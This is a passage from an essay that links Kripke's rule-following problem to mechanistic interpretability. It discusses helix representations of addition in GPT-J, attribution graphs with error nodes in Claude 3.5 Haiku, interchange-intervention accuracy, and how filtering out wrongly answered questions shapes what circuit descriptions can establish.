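Kripke's own answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual speaker. Other people accept that someone means addition by "+" if her answers generally agree with theirs, and they correct her when an answer doesn't. Barman and colleagues summarize this as the view that an extension of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction.

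This view agrees with what most people would say about the false labels. A child who learns from a misprinted table that 7 × 8 is 54 is wrong, even though she is repeating what the table taught her, because everyone else will correct her. It also explains why Doshi and colleagues could call labels "corrupted" before training any network. They ran a similar experiment on images of handwritten digits, where no formula gives the right answer. An untidy 7 is a 7 because of what its writer meant or how people read it, and a false label is one that readers would reject.

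The community could, however, judge the same weights by a different standard. If the 1,650 pairs were a secret code, and the network's users relied on it to give 40 for 60 + 50, then 40 would be right and the periodic neurons would interfere with the right answer. This is a strength of the account if one thinks that correctness comes from use. Someone who wants correctness to explain why people agree will object that the account reverses the explanation, and that we would all be making a mistake if everyone started answering 5 to 68 + 57. Kripke's skeptic would ask what fact makes that answer a mistake.

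It is also unclear whether a network takes part in any such practice. During training, it receives something like correction thousands of times, but the correction comes from labels, and the wider community would reject a third of them. After training, it is only run on fixed tests.

More importantly for circuit descriptions, Barman and colleagues point out that the practice of correcting answers doesn't reveal what capacity produces them. In one experiment, they gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, a step-by-step rule for adding and 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 sums right, but followed the steps correctly in only 24 of those cases. The experimenters could mark the steps wrong because they had asked for them, whereas nobody asked the modulo-113 network for exact cosines. Interpretability researchers do correct one another about such networks,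 but when Yip and colleagues showed what the doubled waves contribute, they corrected the earlier description, not the network's weights.

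## Addition in language models, tested on the questions they get right

GPT-J is a language model with about 6 billion weights, trained to predict how a text continues without being given a table of sums. If it continues "36+59=" with 95, that is presumably because most of the sums in its training text are correct. The training labels were whatever came next in each text, including misprints, so they don't define a target function for addition. A researcher who counts 85 as a mistake relies on the generally accepted sum, as Doshi and colleagues did when they called some of their labels corrupted. Researchers also leave much more of a language model unexplained than of a one-layer network.

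### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. The models had done significantly worse when given only the sum, so the researchers instructed GPT-J and Pythia to output only a number, and told Llama that a correct addition problem followed. Accuracy had therefore already influenced how the questions were worded.

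They describe how GPT-J represents a number with nine quantities: the number itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that goes around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a helix. Each circle records how far the number has gone around, as a fraction of a full turn:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, leaving out full turns |
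|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The last column gives the position of 95 on every circle. Half a turn at period 10 means the number ends in 5. Because 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, only the straight-line part distinguishes them. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, as the modulo-113 network does.

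Some of the description came from the researchers' choices. They found the period of 2 when they analyzed the numbers from 0 to 360 but not when they included 361, and they chose 100 partly because we count in tens. They acknowledge that the analysis is sensitive to the range of numbers and rely on later experiments to show that the model uses these periods.

The main experiment is activation patching, which moves activity from one run of a model into another. The researchers run GPT-J on 36 + 59 and store its activity at the first number. Then they run it on, say, 12 + 59, insert the stored activity, and measure how much the logit for 95 rises. At the layer where the effect is greatest, the logit rises by an average of 8.34 over 100 pairs of questions. Inserting the helix's approximation of the stored activity instead raises it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. An approximation using the nine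 directions in which the activity varies most raises it by 6.13, and one using a polynomial with nine terms raises it by 3.09.

The helix does less well on some other tasks. It recovers only 66 percent of the effect when GPT-J multiplies by 1.5. When GPT-J judges whether a number is odd or even, the helix produces a slightly larger effect than the real activity, 1.11 against 0.98, but as with the cleaned modulo-113 network, the larger effect does not make it a more faithful description.

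Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at the parts of GPT-J that handle the helix. They kept about 1 percent of the neurons, replaced the activity of all the others with its average, and found that GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of the neurons they had kept with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of that performance. But they could not isolate the step at which the neurons turn the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. They suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock.

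They also found that averaging out some neurons raised the logit for the right answer without improving accuracy. They suggest that removing these neurons helps a lot on a few questions and makes no difference on others, but they did not investigate further.

Even a very small amount of unexplained variance can matter. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted only a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, it explained 99.7 percent of the variance. But adding along this line gave the right answer to fewer than 20 percent of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80 percent of them right. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the unexplained 0.3 percent corresponds to a typical error of √0.003 × 29, or about 1.6. When two numbers are each off by about that much, their total is seldom within half a unit of the correct sum. They attribute the failures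 to noise in the linear representation, which here means whatever the line leaves out.

### Leaving out the wrong answers

In all their patching experiments, Kantamneni and Tegmark use only prompts that the model completes correctly, "to reduce noise". For GPT-J, this excludes about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums.

The rule makes sense because patching measures how far some activity restores the logit for the true sum. If GPT-J answers 85 to 36 + 59, restoring the logit for 95 would not restore anything GPT-J did. Some wrong answers may also have little to do with arithmetic, since nearly half weren't numbers.

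The researchers decided which parts of GPT-J belong to the circuit by patching only on questions the model had answered correctly. They would therefore leave out a component that matters only when GPT-J wrongly answers 85, because it would have no effect on any question they kept. Leaving it out would be right in a description of how GPT-J adds correctly, but not in a description of how it answers addition questions.

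GPT-J gives the sum on 8,050 questions and something else on the remaining 1,950. The filter removes exactly those 1,950, so the questions it keeps cannot distinguish this description from the false claim that GPT-J always gives the sum. The function described here is like quus, the rival to addition that Kripke's skeptic invented, except that GPT-J actually computes it.

Researchers could avoid the filter by measuring the logit for whatever answer the model gave. The experiment would then test how well the helix restores GPT-J's own behavior, including the answer 85. This would hardly change the results for Llama, which gets only about 200 sums wrong, but it would add about 2,280 questions for Pythia. The average would also mix arithmetic with whatever causes the answers that aren't numbers. Researchers could report those answers separately without deciding that they are noise.

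### Answers that are off by ten

Kantamneni and Tegmark first set GPT-J's wrong answers aside, then examine them in an appendix. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is ten too low 45.7 percent of the time and ten too high 27.9 percent of the time. To explain these errors, they considered whether GPT-J might fail to carry the 1 when it forms the helix for the sum, or might form the right helix but convert it to the wrong number.

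The researchers rejected failed carrying as the explanation for answers that are ten too low, because the last digits in those questions did not add up to 10 or more significantly more often than usual. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the sum also get high scores. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high.

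The helix predicts this pattern fairly well. If the four circles contribute waves of equal height, as in the simplified version of the modulo-113 network, the right answer, 95, scores 4. The answer 94 scores only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they match 95 exactly at periods 2, 5 and 10 and differ only slightly at period 100. A small disturbance could therefore change the answer from 95 to 85 much more easily than to 94.

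The researchers tested the helix on right answers, and it also accounts for many of the wrong ones, which is good evidence for it. It doesn't predict which questions GPT-J will get wrong, or explain the answers that aren't numbers. The researchers could test their preferred explanation more directly by checking, when GPT-J answers 85 instead of 95, whether its internal activity fits the helix for 85 or the helix for 95. They would need addition to call 85 a mistake, but not to find out where it comes from.

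### Error nodes

Researchers at Anthropic keep the unexplained activity in their descriptions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. The transcoder has 30 million units called features, of which about 235 are active on average at each piece of text. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5".

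The imitation is imperfect. If the neurons in one layer contribute 10 to some quantity and the features contribute only 8, the researchers add the missing 2 as an error node. With the error nodes included, the imitation matches Haiku's activity and logits exactly on the question they are studying. The companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) defines error nodes as the discrepancy between the two models. The word "error" refers to the transcoder's mistakes, not Haiku's. Researchers can calculate an error node without knowing that 36 + 59 is 95, and the calculation is the same when Haiku's answer is wrong.

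The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features and error nodes influence one another and the answer. For 36 + 59, some features add the last digits, 6 and 9, and indicate that the sum ends in 5. Others add the rough sizes of the numbers and indicate that the sum is near 92. Together they favor 95.

The share of influence that comes from error nodes varies. Averaged over layers, the Haiku transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. In one sample graph from a 10-million-feature transcoder, 61 percent of the influence on the answer traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes. When a request for malware was disguised with strange spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused. These figures describe the method in general, and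 the share for 36 + 59 could be larger or smaller.

Adding back the difference would make any set of features match exactly on each question, so the exact match is not evidence for these features. The test is whether the imitation still behaves like Haiku when disturbed. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the changes differ more in later layers.

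Ameisen and colleagues therefore also disturbed Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The sum is wrong, but the test of the graph succeeded, because the part that handles rough size still puts the answer in the nineties, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. They warn readers to take such number games "with a grain of salt".

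These papers select questions differently from the helix study. The researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 two-digit sums, whether or not Haiku got them right. They could also have traced a wrong answer, since an attribution graph can trace any answer. Haiku gets their addition example right, but Lindsey and colleagues say they selected examples for what they could learn from them. They call their examples success cases, based on the researchers' understanding rather than on whether Haiku answered correctly, and estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

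Ameisen and colleagues did filter for correctness when they tested a transcoder without error nodes. They replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with the transcoder's features and checked whether the most likely next piece of text stayed the same. It did for 50 percent of the test prompts. They had kept only prompts where the model predicted the next piece of text correctly, with a confidence below 80 percent. Their footnote explains that the upper limit removes "boring" cases, but gives no reason for requiring correct predictions. In ordinary text, a "correct" prediction is only one that matches what the writer put next, so the 50 percent doesn't show how often the features reproduce the model's departures from the text.

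### Interchange interventions

When Haiku answers 98, the researchers judge the graph by how well it predicts the model's behavior when they disturb it. The theory of causal abstraction generalizes this kind of test. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, meaning systems where one can set a part to a chosen value and observe the effect. The algorithm is a good description if setting one of its parts has the same result as setting the matching part of the network.

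Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 5. A researcher proposes that it first adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, she runs the network on a base question, 1 + 1 + 1, and a donor question, 2 + 4 + 0, whose first two numbers add up to 1 modulo 5. She then reruns the base question, replacing the activity of those neurons with their activity from the donor run. If her proposal is right, the network should now add the donor's 1 to the base's third number, 1, and answer 2. The correct answers to the original questions are 3 for the base and 1 for the donor.

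This is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *MIB* calls the predicted answer the counterfactual label. This label does not come from the training data, because nobody trained the network on runs that mix two questions.

Now suppose the network has one flaw. When the first two numbers are 3 and 4, in that order, it stores 0 instead of 2, so it answers 3 + 4 + 1 with 1 instead of 3. Algorithm B has the same steps as A but includes this flaw. There are 125 questions, so there are 15,625 pairs of base and donor.

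| Pairs tested | A, which adds | B, which adds with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 96% | 100% |
| Donors whose first number is 3 | 80% | 100% |
| Only questions the network answers correctly | 100% | 100% |

A fails whenever the donor begins with 3 and 4, which is one donor in 25. Testing only correctly answered questions removes those donors, so the difference between A and B disappears. Interchange interventions therefore don't assume that the network should add. The researcher can propose an algorithm that makes the same mistakes as the network, but this will improve her score only if she tests questions where the mistakes occur.

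The table also shows how much the score depends on the choice of swaps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which swaps to evaluate.

A researcher can also score an algorithm against the network's own answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose replacing part of a network with the matching part of the algorithm and requiring that the network's answer stay the same with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated error rate. Researchers can estimate ε from questions without labels. In the example, putting A's stored sum into the network changes the answer to 3 + 4 + 1 from 1 to 3. It also changes the answers to the other four questions that begin with 3 and 4, so ε is 5 out of 125, or 4 percent. Measured against the true sums, the same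 replacement would raise accuracy from 96 to 100 percent.

Palumbo and colleagues criticize interchange intervention accuracy for comparing only final answers, without directly checking that the intermediate steps agree. They also require testing several steps together, since small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5 percent of questions, and no two are wrong on the same question, then every question has a mistake at one of the steps. They point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the parts of the modulo-113 description one at a time, but not cumulatively.

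### Scores below 100 percent

*Causal Abstraction* breaks down one form of exact abstraction into three operations. A researcher may ignore some of the network's variables, treat several variables as one, or treat several values of a variable as the same. All three are abstractions, so an algorithm that matches the network exactly in this way contains no idealization. An algorithm that scores 96 percent does contain one. Algorithm A represents the network as storing a 2 where the network has a 0.

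The 96 percent score alone doesn't show where the idealization is. A network could get that score by failing on a random 4 percent of swaps, or by following A on most questions and a different procedure on the rest. The score also doesn't show whether the algorithm or the network is wrong, since that again depends on whether A is what the network should do.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee 2026) treats interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness, and on such a scale 96 percent is a good result.

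### Several algorithms for one network

Even a perfect score doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions and searched them exhaustively for explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, perfectly computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested just two candidate algorithms. One computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" and then combines them, and the other checks for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1". Both fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, each in more than one place.

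Looking for a circuit first and then interpreting it led to the same difficulty. Many different parts of the network each reproduced all its answers, and each of these circuits had several valid interpretations.

More than one algorithm can fit the same network, partly because the researcher chooses how to translate activity into the algorithm's variables. XOR has only four possible questions, so a neuron takes at most four different values, and many ways of labeling them 0 and 1 fit some algorithm. A larger task allows more swaps of activity between questions, which rules out more algorithms, but a larger network also has more places to look for one that fits. The evidence for the modulo-113 circuit is stronger because the same few frequencies appear at every stage of the network.

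The finding also affects which neurons count as a remainder, because a neuron in one of the perfect circuits may lie outside another. A researcher who found the second circuit first could delete the neuron, see that no answer changes, and call it noise. Because the network makes no mistakes, even complete agreement about the right answers wouldn't help her choose between the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations have to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows it, but finding out what the network is really doing requires stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence together.

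### What a limited number of experiments can settle

Larger networks have too many possible swaps to try them all. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims about a mechanism a finite number of interventions can establish. The answer depends on the information distance, D, which is the average information each trial gives for telling the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim.

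A researcher might test the claim that a group of components passes more than 90 percent of swaps, with a risk of 5 percent and trials that either succeed or fail. If the true rate is 95 percent, D is about 0.0167, and she needs at least 180 trials on average. If the true rate is 91 percent, she needs at least about 5,200.

Keeping only the questions that GPT-J answers correctly can reduce D to zero. No number of these questions can show that the model also gives the correct sum on the rest.

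He, Wu and colleagues also trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 were 100 percent accurate. At a threshold of 90 percent, the smallest group of units that passed the swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. In language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, but each claim includes a threshold that the researchers chose. At a threshold of 95 percent, the circuit in one language model grew from two components to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training. A component can therefore enter or leave the circuit because its group's score crosses the chosen threshold.

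If several descriptions can fit one network, it helps to know when two of them are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, algorithms A and B are different, because a network that follows A exactly answers 3 + 4 + 1 with 3, while one that follows B exactly answers 1.

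In practice nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit. They check whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of another variant of the same network or to that of a variant of the other network. If neither is reliably closer, they conclude that the two networks share an interpretation. Their score runs from 0, when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart, to 1.

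The test used six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. With 100 networks for each program, the sorting programs averaged a score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. The method thus separated the two approaches without anyone having to describe them.

This approach requires someone to decide beforehand which components are outside the circuit, because researchers change those components to make variants. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate but could make different mistakes, so two networks with the same program could disagree on up to 8 percent of lists and still count as having the same interpretation.
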